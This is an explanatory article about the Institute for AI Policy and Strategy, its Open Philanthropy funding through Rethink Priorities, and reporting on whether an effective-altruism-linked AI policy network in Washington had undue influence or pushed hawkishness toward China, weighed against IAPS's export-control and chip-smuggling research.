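# The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the debate over Open Philanthropy's AI policy network in Washington

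## What IAPS is and what the grant records show

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank that researches US policy on advanced artificial intelligence, mainly as it relates to national security. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, launched it in 2023. Its largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023 and 2024, reporters and critics wrote about a network of think tanks, fellowships and researchers in Washington that was funded by Open Philanthropy and had ties to the effective altruism movement. IAPS was a young and minor member of that network.

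Critics accused the network of undue influence and of hawkishness toward China. They said the funding gave a donor's concerns more weight in policy than their merits or public support warranted, often without disclosure. They also said the network preferred to confront or restrain China rather than cooperate with it. The charge of undue influence starts from the funding, and Open Philanthropy published the amounts of its grants to IAPS.

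### The movement, the funder and the charity

Effective altruists try to use evidence and explicit estimates to work out how a given sum of money or a career can do the most good. Some fund malaria prevention and others campaign against factory farming. A sizeable part of the movement gives priority to preventing catastrophes that could kill very large numbers of people, and AI is among its main concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics call the attack a distraction from growing public concern about the technology.

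Open Philanthropy developed alongside that movement. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. According to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), it has allocated more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes that include global health, biosecurity and AI safety.

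Marcus A. Davis and Peter Wildeford founded the charity Rethink Priorities in 2018 because, according to Davis, too few organisations were comparing charitable causes rigorously enough to guide donors. Its researchers study farmed fish and insects, health programmes in poor countries, public opinion, and the possibility of machine consciousness. Wildeford later stepped down as co-chief executive but stayed on to work on AI. Rethink Priorities said at the time that he would also continue as Chief Advisory Executive of IAPS.

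### From research team to institute

Rethink Priorities was doing paid research on AI governance, the study of the laws, standards and institutions that might steer the technology, at least two years before IAPS existed. A reader commenting on Rethink Priorities' posted plans for 2026 described IAPS as the charity's former AI Governance and Strategy team, spun out as a separate organization. Davis says the charity "incubated" the institute. Rethink Priorities' launch notice, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, gave the mission as reducing the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

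The institute began with three teams, according to IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The AI regulation team worked on US standards and legislation. It studied how the government should set up an agency to regulate advanced AI, how rules could change quickly without becoming careless, and what lessons the regulation of other industries offered. The compute governance team studied the chips and data centres that AI depends on. It initially focused on US export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, and examined their effects and which changes to the rules or their enforcement would be feasible and useful. The international governance and China team covered possible international regimes for frontier AI, relations between China and the West, and policy and technology inside China.

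Staff worked from San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford. They wrote long research papers, as well as quick briefings for officials who needed an answer soon. Some of the work was never meant for publication, so outsiders can judge the institute on only part of what policymakers received from it.

By November 2026, the text of IAPS's home page, *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI*, listed teams for frontier security, compute policy and international strategy. It no longer listed a team named for regulation, and national security now came first.

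### How fiscal sponsorship works

IAPS began as a fiscally sponsored project, which means that an established charity provided its legal status and was responsible for it. American tax law lets donors deduct gifts to a registered charity, and sponsorship allows a new group to receive such gifts without the time and paperwork of registering itself. The donor usually pays the sponsor, which sets the money aside for the project and handles payroll, contracts and tax returns for a fee.

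Rethink Priorities offers this as a service. According to Impala Digital's profile *Rethink Priorities*, the charity had supported 12 projects since July 2022. Their direct costs came to $5.1 million in 2023 alone. In a call for new projects for 2024, the charity promised that founders would keep "autonomy and decision-making authority" while it supplied operational support and financial oversight.

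Although that promise was addressed to people outside the charity, IAPS came from inside it. IAPS says on its governance page that it is accountable to Rethink Priorities' board of directors and that the charity's operations department meets its administrative needs. According to Rethink Priorities' staff handbook, *Benefits and Perks*, dated December 2025, the charity provides IAPS employees' benefits. Davis counted IAPS's work among the charity's outputs for 2025 but left IAPS's expenses out of the charity's core budget for 2026.

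IAPS's sponsor, Rethink Priorities, also depended on Open Philanthropy, which makes the charge of undue influence harder to dismiss. In 2025 Open Philanthropy commissioned reports from Rethink Priorities on health systems and farmed salmon, paid for surveys on public attitudes to AI, and agreed to match up to $400,000 of donations to the charity's global health work. Nothing suggests that the board pressed IAPS to serve the funder's interests. But the board had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Open Philanthropy, so it was a weak check on the funder's influence.

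It is uncertain whether Rethink Priorities is still IAPS's sponsor in late 2026. The separation was due in summer 2026, according to IAPS's *Finance Manager* (2026), a January job advert for the institute's first dedicated finance employee. The institute's website still carried a notice of the sponsorship after it posted O'Brien's *After Mythos* (2026), a set of proposals on frontier AI and national security, in mid-May. The notice is missing from two later adverts, IAPS's *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* in August and IAPS's *Frontier Security Researcher/Senior Researcher* in September. This is only weak evidence that the separation is complete or nearly so, because job adverts leave out a great deal.

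### The grants

Open Philanthropy's money reached this work in six awards. Three went to Rethink Priorities before IAPS had any grant in its own name.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Rethink Priorities (contract) | $612,185 | Research projects on AI governance |
| March 2022 | Rethink Priorities | $2,728,319 over two years | Expanding AI governance research |
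| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | $154,801 | AI governance research, with a focus on hardware security features |
| January 2024 | IAPS | $3,011,895 (originally $2,916,898) | Salaries and operating costs, including researcher development |
| April 2024 | IAPS | $828,049 | Salaries and operating costs, including researcher development |
| April 2025 | IAPS | $11,510,081 over two years | General support |

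The relationship began with Open Philanthropy buying research. On the page for the 2021 contract, it wrote that the results "may help inform our AI policy grantmaking strategy". The researchers were therefore advising the funder on a field in which they would become a larger grantee. This is fairly common among foundations, and Open Philanthropy disclosed it even though it does not normally publish this kind of agreement. But it means that influence could also run from the researchers to the donor.

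With the March 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy moved from funding projects to funding growth. It made its first grant to IAPS by name in January 2024, just before the two-year 2022 grant would have run out, so the new grant looks like a continuation of the earlier support under a new name. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, an entry in Longterm Wiki, an online database that copies the funder's records, gives the revised figure as $3,011,895 and dates the revision to July 2024. By then Open Philanthropy had added $828,049 for the same purposes.

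The news site Semafor reported on IAPS in October 2023, three months before the January grant. At the time, the funder listed the institute's money under its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, so a search of the grants for the institute's name would have found nothing. The link was public, but readers had to know who the sponsor was to find it.

With the revised figure, the three grants to IAPS by name total $15,350,025, three-quarters of it from the April 2025 grant. Adding the three earlier awards to Rethink Priorities raises the total to about $18.8 million. The smaller figure is safer to quote because the grant pages don't show how much of the earlier money paid for the people who became IAPS. Either sum is modest by the funder's standards. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI safety group Redwood Research runs on a single $36 million grant from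 the same source.

No later grant to IAPS is known. Longterm Wiki's records contained only these three as of April 2026. The database is a copy and could be missing a newer grant. It contains at least one error, since Longterm Wiki's *Grant* transposes two digits of the April 2023 award in one place. But there was no obvious reason to expect a new grant yet, because the 2025 grant covers two years, which puts a renewal in about the spring of 2027.

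### How much of IAPS the money pays for

The funder's exact share of IAPS's income is unknown. A project under fiscal sponsorship normally files no tax return of its own, and its income is included in the sponsor's accounts rather than reported separately. In the January 2026 advert, IAPS expected to spend about $10 million a year and to have about 50 staff by the end of 2026. That forecast is the only budget figure available. Spread evenly over its two years, the April 2025 grant comes to roughly $5.76 million a year, or a little under 60% of that budget.

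This is only a rough guide, because the institute may have spent the grant unevenly and the budget shows planned spending, not income. The remaining two-fifths may come from unrelated donors, savings, or Coefficient Giving by an indirect route. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, which leaves foundations and individuals, but it is not clear which ones. Its tax returns should narrow the range considerably once it files as a separate charity.

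Even so, the estimate supports the conclusion that if Coefficient Giving declined to renew, IAPS would have to find a very large replacement or shrink. It has been expanding on the assumption that the money will continue. In August 2026 it was advertising a new 45-seat office in Washington's Dupont Circle and a fellowship that brings 30 people to the city every six months, a cohort it hoped to double.

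### What "recommended" and "general support" mean

Each of these records uses the phrase "Open Philanthropy recommended". The organisation's staff investigate a possible recipient and propose a sum, and a donor, most often Good Ventures, makes the payment. The April 2025 award therefore also appears on Good Ventures' own website, under the title *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The distinction matters little to a critic of the network, because Open Philanthropy's staff chose IAPS and the money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune.

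"General support" matters more, because it pays for an organisation's overall running costs rather than a particular study. The two 2024 grants, for salaries and operating costs, worked in much the same way. A donor who gives on these terms has not ordered a paper on chip exports or a bill to license AI models, and the institute can choose its own subjects. But general support also makes a think tank more dependent on its donor, because losing it may mean losing staff rather than a single project.

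The April 2023 award is the exception, because Open Philanthropy named a subject for it, hardware security features, meaning protections built into chips. Three years later, IAPS still listed "hardware-enabled mechanisms" among its focus areas in compute policy. A critic could fairly cite this as a case where the funder's interest and the institute's agenda match on a specific topic. It is much harder to tell which came first, because researchers often propose the subject of a grant and the funder then writes it into the purpose line.

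Grant records alone don't show whether a donor influenced a grantee's conclusions. If Open Philanthropy wanted more people in Washington to worry about catastrophic risks from AI, it could tell a grantee what to write, or it could fund researchers who already held that worry. The entries in a grants database would be identical. In the second case, nobody has interfered with the researchers' conclusions, but the money still pays for more staff, briefings and office space devoted to the donor's concerns than there would otherwise have been.

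So the records support the part of the undue-influence charge that concerns IAPS's size, because Open Philanthropy's money made the institute much larger than it would otherwise have been. To show that the funder controlled IAPS's conclusions, a critic would need different evidence, such as a grant agreement with conditions on content, a draft that changed after the funder read it, or a paper that the institute dropped because the funder objected.

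## What reporters wrote about the network and about IAPS

The fullest account of the network is a series that Brendan Bordelon wrote for Politico in late 2023. Its two longest articles are *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published on 13 October, and *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, published on 30 December. Neither names IAPS. The articles in between covered the RAND Corporation, a think tank, and congressional staff whose salaries came from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

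Bordelon made several allegations about Open Philanthropy's funding in Washington. Some have much better support than others, and only some could apply to a think tank like IAPS.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The October article began with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work temporarily in government or at think tanks. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

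A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, allows nonprofits to pay such salaries. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Stretton said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, or draft legislation that could benefit their backers. Stretton also described the fellows as the AI industry's staff, which is accurate only if Open Philanthropy counts as part of the industry.

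Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had taken no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Bordelon found an August 2022 document that is in some tension with those answers. Open Philanthropy wrote in it that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

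It is harder to tell what the fellows changed. Two of them attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Senator Martin Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Bordelon did not identify any provision that a fellow had written.

The programme kept growing. The Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagreed widely about effective altruism, and some had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments.

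### Money for think tanks

Open Philanthropy gave far more to think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University received $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, which was nearly all of its funding. RAND received $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, received several grants, including one in 2020 that supported the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

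Bordelon's strongest evidence of influence on policy concerned RAND. In April 2023, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of another policy network. He wrote that about 40 congressional staff had already seen it, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott wanted it private because it was unfinished.

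In December, Bordelon reported that RAND had played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. According to a later letter to RAND, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. Politico's newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported that RAND's staff were uneasy too.

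The grantees all denied that the money shaped their conclusions. Hiday said RAND had strict rules against influence by funders. CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from a broad range of sources. Outsiders can't test these assurances, and a think tank controlled by a donor would probably give the same ones.

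Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bordelon that managers there repeatedly pushed staff towards "global catastrophic biological risks" to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated its first grant from the funder in 2016. This is one former employee's word against the centre's, and it concerns pandemics more than AI. But it shows how a grantee could change its agenda to suit a donor without being told to.

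Several other critics asked Bordelon for anonymity because they feared losing money from funders linked to effective altruism. The series' most repeated phrase, "an epic infiltration", came from one of them.

### Present harms and existential risk

The critics Bordelon quoted also objected to which risks the money drew attention to. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued that Congress has little patience for technology and may legislate on AI only once. If it used that chance to address hypothetical disasters, he argued, companies would escape rules on the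 products they were already selling.

Hiday answered that analysts could study both kinds of risk at once. Levine said that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees in AI policy did not share its worries about catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, pointed out that people had dismissed its work on pandemics as speculative before COVID. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to the movement, said Washington could handle both kinds of risk. But he also called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI, which lends some support to the critics' view that the two causes compete.

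Nobody in either article measured whether one set of concerns had displaced the other, though Representative Ted Lieu told Bordelon that very few of the people warning about existential threats asked for rules on facial recognition. But Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told the technology site VentureBeat in January 2024 that the Pentagon had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists arrived. Beall said anyone who thought they were duping officials was wrong.

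### Licensing and the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The most damaging allegation was that the network's preferred policy would enrich companies close to its funder. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few firms could afford to comply, so licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

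Levine argued the reverse, that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the companies that build them, and that smaller developers "need not be subject to such requirements". Both arguments can be right, depending on where lawmakers set the threshold. A startup well below it gains an advantage over OpenAI, but one that wants to build a rival to OpenAI's best model has to pay for compliance before it has OpenAI's revenue.

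Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2016 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. When Bordelon wrote, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Matheny had just joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

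Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That largely answers the suspicion of personal profit, but some conflict remains because the charity has more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

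The two companies' positions also fit the allegation badly. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic had closer personal ties to Open Philanthropy. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, gave Bordelon a simpler explanation, that many in the movement sincerely think it is safer to have a few closely watched companies than many. If he is right, greed is not why they support licensing, though it could still entrench the leading firms.

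### Disclosure

David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected that Open Philanthropy was using Horizon to obscure where the fellows' money came from. He said "there should be full disclosure" and compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy experts through a separate foundation. Venkatasubramanian called the network's influence "all kind of hidden".

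Yet much of Bordelon's evidence came from the websites of Horizon and Open Philanthropy. Four days after the October article, Lazzaro (2023) overstated the secrecy when she wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The better complaint is that the disclosure was patchy, since Levine would not give a running total for the fellowships and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. A constituent reading about a senator's bill also had no reason to look up who paid a fellow, although a determined reporter could find out.

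### Semafor's report on IAPS

On 20 October 2023, a week after Politico's first article, Semafor published the only known press report from that period to name IAPS. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. IAPS had begun publishing research the month before.

Matsakis traced the institute's money through Rethink Priorities to Open Philanthropy, which matches the grant records. But Matsakis called Rethink Priorities the institute's funder rather than its parent, and readers could mistake the $2.7 million grant in the article for IAPS's own budget.

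Matsakis also reported that IAPS "has been coordinating" with CNAS, another Open Philanthropy grantee, citing one unnamed person "familiar with the matter" and giving no details. Neither organisation returned her requests for comment, although CNAS had answered Politico's questions for its article a week earlier. Think tanks that work on the same subject often read each other's drafts, and coordination of that kind would be unremarkable. An agreement on which officials to lobby and what to ask for would be good evidence of a network acting together. IAPS and CNAS published a paper together in 2025, so some earlier contact is plausible, but what they were doing in 2023 remains unknown.

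In a passage marked as opinion, Matsakis placed IAPS in a "broad ideological tradition" that worries mainly about AI displacing humans as the most powerful beings on the planet, and argued that lawmakers should also listen to people "outside this bubble". Placing IAPS in that tradition was a fair inference from its stated mission, but Matsakis cited no IAPS paper in support. Elsewhere in the article, Matsakis wrote that some of the new groups wanted limits on advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports to China, but did not say whether IAPS was one of them.

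The same article covered the similarly named Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which had met with two dozen lawmakers and planned to start formal lobbying. Matsakis did not report any such meetings or lobbying plans for IAPS.

### Which allegations fit IAPS

The allegation about think-tank funding applies to IAPS, though on a much smaller scale. In October 2023, the largest Open Philanthropy grant behind its work was $2.7 million, compared with $97 million for CSET. The complaint about disclosure applies in a mild form, because Open Philanthropy's grant pages then listed the money under Rethink Priorities.

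The concern about attention applies more to the institute's purpose than to its effects. IAPS had been publishing for only a few weeks when Bordelon described a Congress already preoccupied with catastrophe, so it can't have done much to cause that preoccupation.

There is little evidence linking IAPS to the licensing proposals. The institute's early plans for research on a US regulator were related to licensing, but neither Bordelon nor Matsakis connected IAPS to the Blumenthal and Hawley plan or to Alstott's proposal. IAPS takes no money from companies, so its known financial connection to Anthropic is through Moskovitz. Neither reporter described IAPS paying the salary of anyone in Congress or a federal agency, the practice that drew the sharpest ethical criticism.

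### How far the network prevailed

The network's record by the end of 2024 was mixed, despite Bordelon's headline that it "took over Washington". RAND's part in the executive order was a success, but the network had less success in Congress, where most of the controversy over fellows lay. In 2024 Politico described a rival campaign, led by IBM and Meta, that also included Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists presented AI as a business opportunity and warned that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

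Politico credited the campaign with changing lawmakers' minds. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". Lieu, who had once described himself as "freaked out" by such systems, now wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent. The campaign was probably only partly responsible for Lieu's change, since he had already told Bordelon in 2023 that he was unsure about the existential threat.

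Congress had still passed no significant AI regulation when ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* appeared in 2024. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC's reporters that the industry's campaign had worked. The number of organisations lobbying on AI had nearly tripled in 2023, to 460. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 lobbyists working on AI that year, while Bordelon had found a little over a dozen Horizon fellows. A fellow inside a senator's office may well have more influence than a lobbyist outside it. Even so, Congress did not pass the licensing law that the network was accused of seeking, which makes it hard to argue that the network dominated Congress.

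### Later coverage

In 2023 most critics were academics and civil rights advocates who thought the network distracted Congress from regulating companies. By November 2025 the loudest was David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who argued that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk to a few donors, including Moskovitz. That total covers research as well as advocacy, so it is a poor measure of what anyone spent on influencing Washington.

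Forlini reported that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting such attacks, but conceded that well-funded groups on the safety side deserve scepticism too. In November, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, repeated earlier critics' complaint about closeness to AI companies, writing as someone who wants AI development stopped.

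The Washington Examiner's reports on Horizon and CSET do not name IAPS. Pirate Wires (2026) began its own attack with the movement's philosophy and Anthropic's wealth.

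## The charge of hawkishness toward China, set against IAPS's publications

Jacob Davis, a writer for the socialist magazine Jacobin, has argued that effective altruists pushed the United States into an economic conflict with China. (He is not Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities.) He made this argument in two Jacobin articles, *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (May 2023) and *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (February 2024).

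Davis's argument begins with CSET, the Georgetown think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. He traces its leading figures to effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, and says they feared advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian governments. At CSET they publicly argued for using export rules to slow China's progress. Several then took White House jobs that let them shape those rules. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment for making them. Davis wrote that the policy "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, and he blamed it for worsening US-China relations.

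In *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (2025), Davis added that the policy had backfired. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that matched or beat American rivals on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power. He suspected that the shortage of chips had pushed Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods.

Davis names several CSET alumni in that essay but not IAPS, and the free portions of the two Jacobin articles don't mention it either. IAPS could not have helped write the October 2022 rules, which predate it. Davis's charge can apply to IAPS only if the institute has since taken the same position.

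### Where the 2022 controls came from

Davis is largely right about the people. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for *Walling Off China* (2025). It found that Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written CSET reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment, and that all three had joined the administration by 2021, along with CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET under the same 1970 law that Horizon's fellows used.

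But others also shaped the policy. The first Trump administration had already restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei, extended American rules to some goods made abroad with American technology, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of its best chipmaking machines. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls on China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* pointed out that the commission was linked to CSET through Matheny, who had worked at both. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed the policy. Biden wanted the chip rules kept narrow, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" on economic competition with China more broadly. Both parties in Congress welcomed the rules, and Republicans asked for more.

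So CSET's alumni did much of the design work for a president who wanted to be tough on China. Without them the rules might have been narrower or come later, but there would very likely still have been some.

### Support for export controls

"Hawkish" could mean supporting export controls, describing AI as a race that America must win, or opposing cooperation with China. IAPS's record differs on each.

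IAPS supports export controls, and much of its work on them concerns enforcement. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) took the October 2022 rules as given and asked how many chips smugglers could get past them. They chose 25,000 top chips a year as the level at which smuggling would partly defeat the policy. They thought that supply would be enough to sustain at least one Chinese lab, and by one estimate OpenAI had used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4.

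Grunewald and Aird then considered two ways of smuggling on that scale. Smugglers could set up shell companies in several countries and place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. Or they could run real cloud computing businesses as fronts, buy in bulk from Nvidia or from server makers, and send a large share of the chips to China. The fronts seemed likely to yield more chips, but sellers vet large buyers more strictly. Combining these rough calculations with a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks from afar, Grunewald and Aird estimated that 5,500 chips would be smuggled in 2025, with a 95% range from 150 to 200,000. They gave a 20% chance that the total would pass 25,000. They assumed that China-linked buyers would try to smuggle in bulk and that the US would take no new steps to stop them.

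Their recommendations were mostly administrative. They were confident that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, should keep a register of who owns controlled chips abroad, and that Congress should give it more money, in the region of $50 million. BIS had nine export control officers overseas at the time, and the one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Grunewald and Aird wanted further study of four other ideas:

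- stricter checks by exporters on their customers
- licences for chip exports to key third countries
- a programme across several agencies to secure the chip supply chain
- help for countries in Southeast Asia to verify who ends up with the chips

Later that month CNAS (2023) published a paper on the same subject, led by its researcher Tim Fist and co-written by Grunewald. It appeared four days after Semafor reported that IAPS and CNAS were coordinating, so this research may be much of what Semafor's source meant.

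Grunewald and Fist returned to the question in June 2025 with CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. By then there was far more evidence. Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers holding 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips. The authors searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Taken at face value, the sellers' stock came to about 100,000 H100s, though the authors called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

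For their own estimate, they modeled the same two smuggling routes, shell companies and cloud fronts, and ran the model repeatedly with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. The median estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. That would be about 10% of the computing power for training AI that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later put the total even higher. Its researchers counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reports alone.

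| Source | What the figure covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, through shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, through cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 |
| Grunewald and Aird | 2025, overall judgement | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | All years through 2025, in H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

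The 2025 paper's median for 2024 is about 25 times the 2023 paper's central guess for the following year, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The 2023 paper's central guess now looks much too low, so that paper doesn't support the charge that IAPS exaggerates the Chinese threat. A better criticism is that the ranges are so wide that almost any outcome would have fallen inside them.

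In the 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist also called for software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, a duty to notify BIS when controlled chips are exported or change hands, and stricter checks by chip companies. They proposed rewards for whistleblowers, private lawsuits against violators and closer work with the intelligence agencies. They also backed the White House's request to raise the BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million.

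Three months earlier, in March 2025, IAPS had gone beyond enforcement. The White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, and IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) urged it to extend the controls to the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to China. IAPS also wanted a review of whether some consumer graphics chips needed stronger controls, and a rule requiring cloud companies to report their sales to Chinese customers. IAPS and Davis drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's success, which IAPS blamed on "insufficient controls established in 2022". That explanation has some merit, since Nvidia had legally sold China modified versions of its best chips until the Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023. But that gap doesn't show that tighter rules would have stopped DeepSeek, and if they had only slowed it down, Davis's point about efficiency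 would still stand.

In the submission, IAPS argued that location checks could allow more exports to places such as the Middle East, and it wanted clear criteria by which more countries could earn easy access to chips. But every change it requested in policy toward China would have tightened restrictions. The charge of hawkishness is accurate if it means that IAPS supports export controls.

### Describing AI as a race

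IAPS's language became more competitive between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird mentioned the danger that rogue states or terrorists might use smuggled chips to develop AI for biological or cyber attacks, a concern that had little to do with beating China. In 2025, IAPS told the White House that America "must not cede territory" in AI as it had in hypersonic weapons and 5G, and concluded its submission by promising to keep the country's "competitive edge in the AI race". Grunewald's *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception* begins its case for enforcement with "If the US is serious about outcompeting China in AI".

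The audience explains some of this. The administration had asked for advice on how to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and a think tank that wanted to be heard had good reason to use the administration's words. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". IAPS was also more restrained than OpenAI, whose comments on the same plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. IAPS used the phrase "AI race" once and named China or Chinese companies only a handful of times, though it wrote often of "adversaries". Most of its submission was about security standards, testing and which agency should do what.

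Still, an official who reads that America is in a race can't tell whether the writer believes it or is being tactful. The claim is also open to dispute. As Transformer reported, China's main national plan for AI doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and concentrates on spreading existing AI through the economy. IAPS's submission put Chinese models about six months behind American ones, but China could be that close without its government trying to win a race to AGI.

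The charge is therefore partly right about race language. IAPS has used it to argue for policies, though less heavily than the companies have.

### Cooperation with China

The charge fails on cooperation. On 31 October 2023, less than four weeks after the first smuggling report, IAPS published *International AI safety dialogues*, a study of meetings where people from different countries discuss AI safety. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) called such meetings "a promising way to reduce large-scale risks" and advised organisers on running them well. Michael Aird, then IAPS's acting co-director, co-wrote both this study and the smuggling report.

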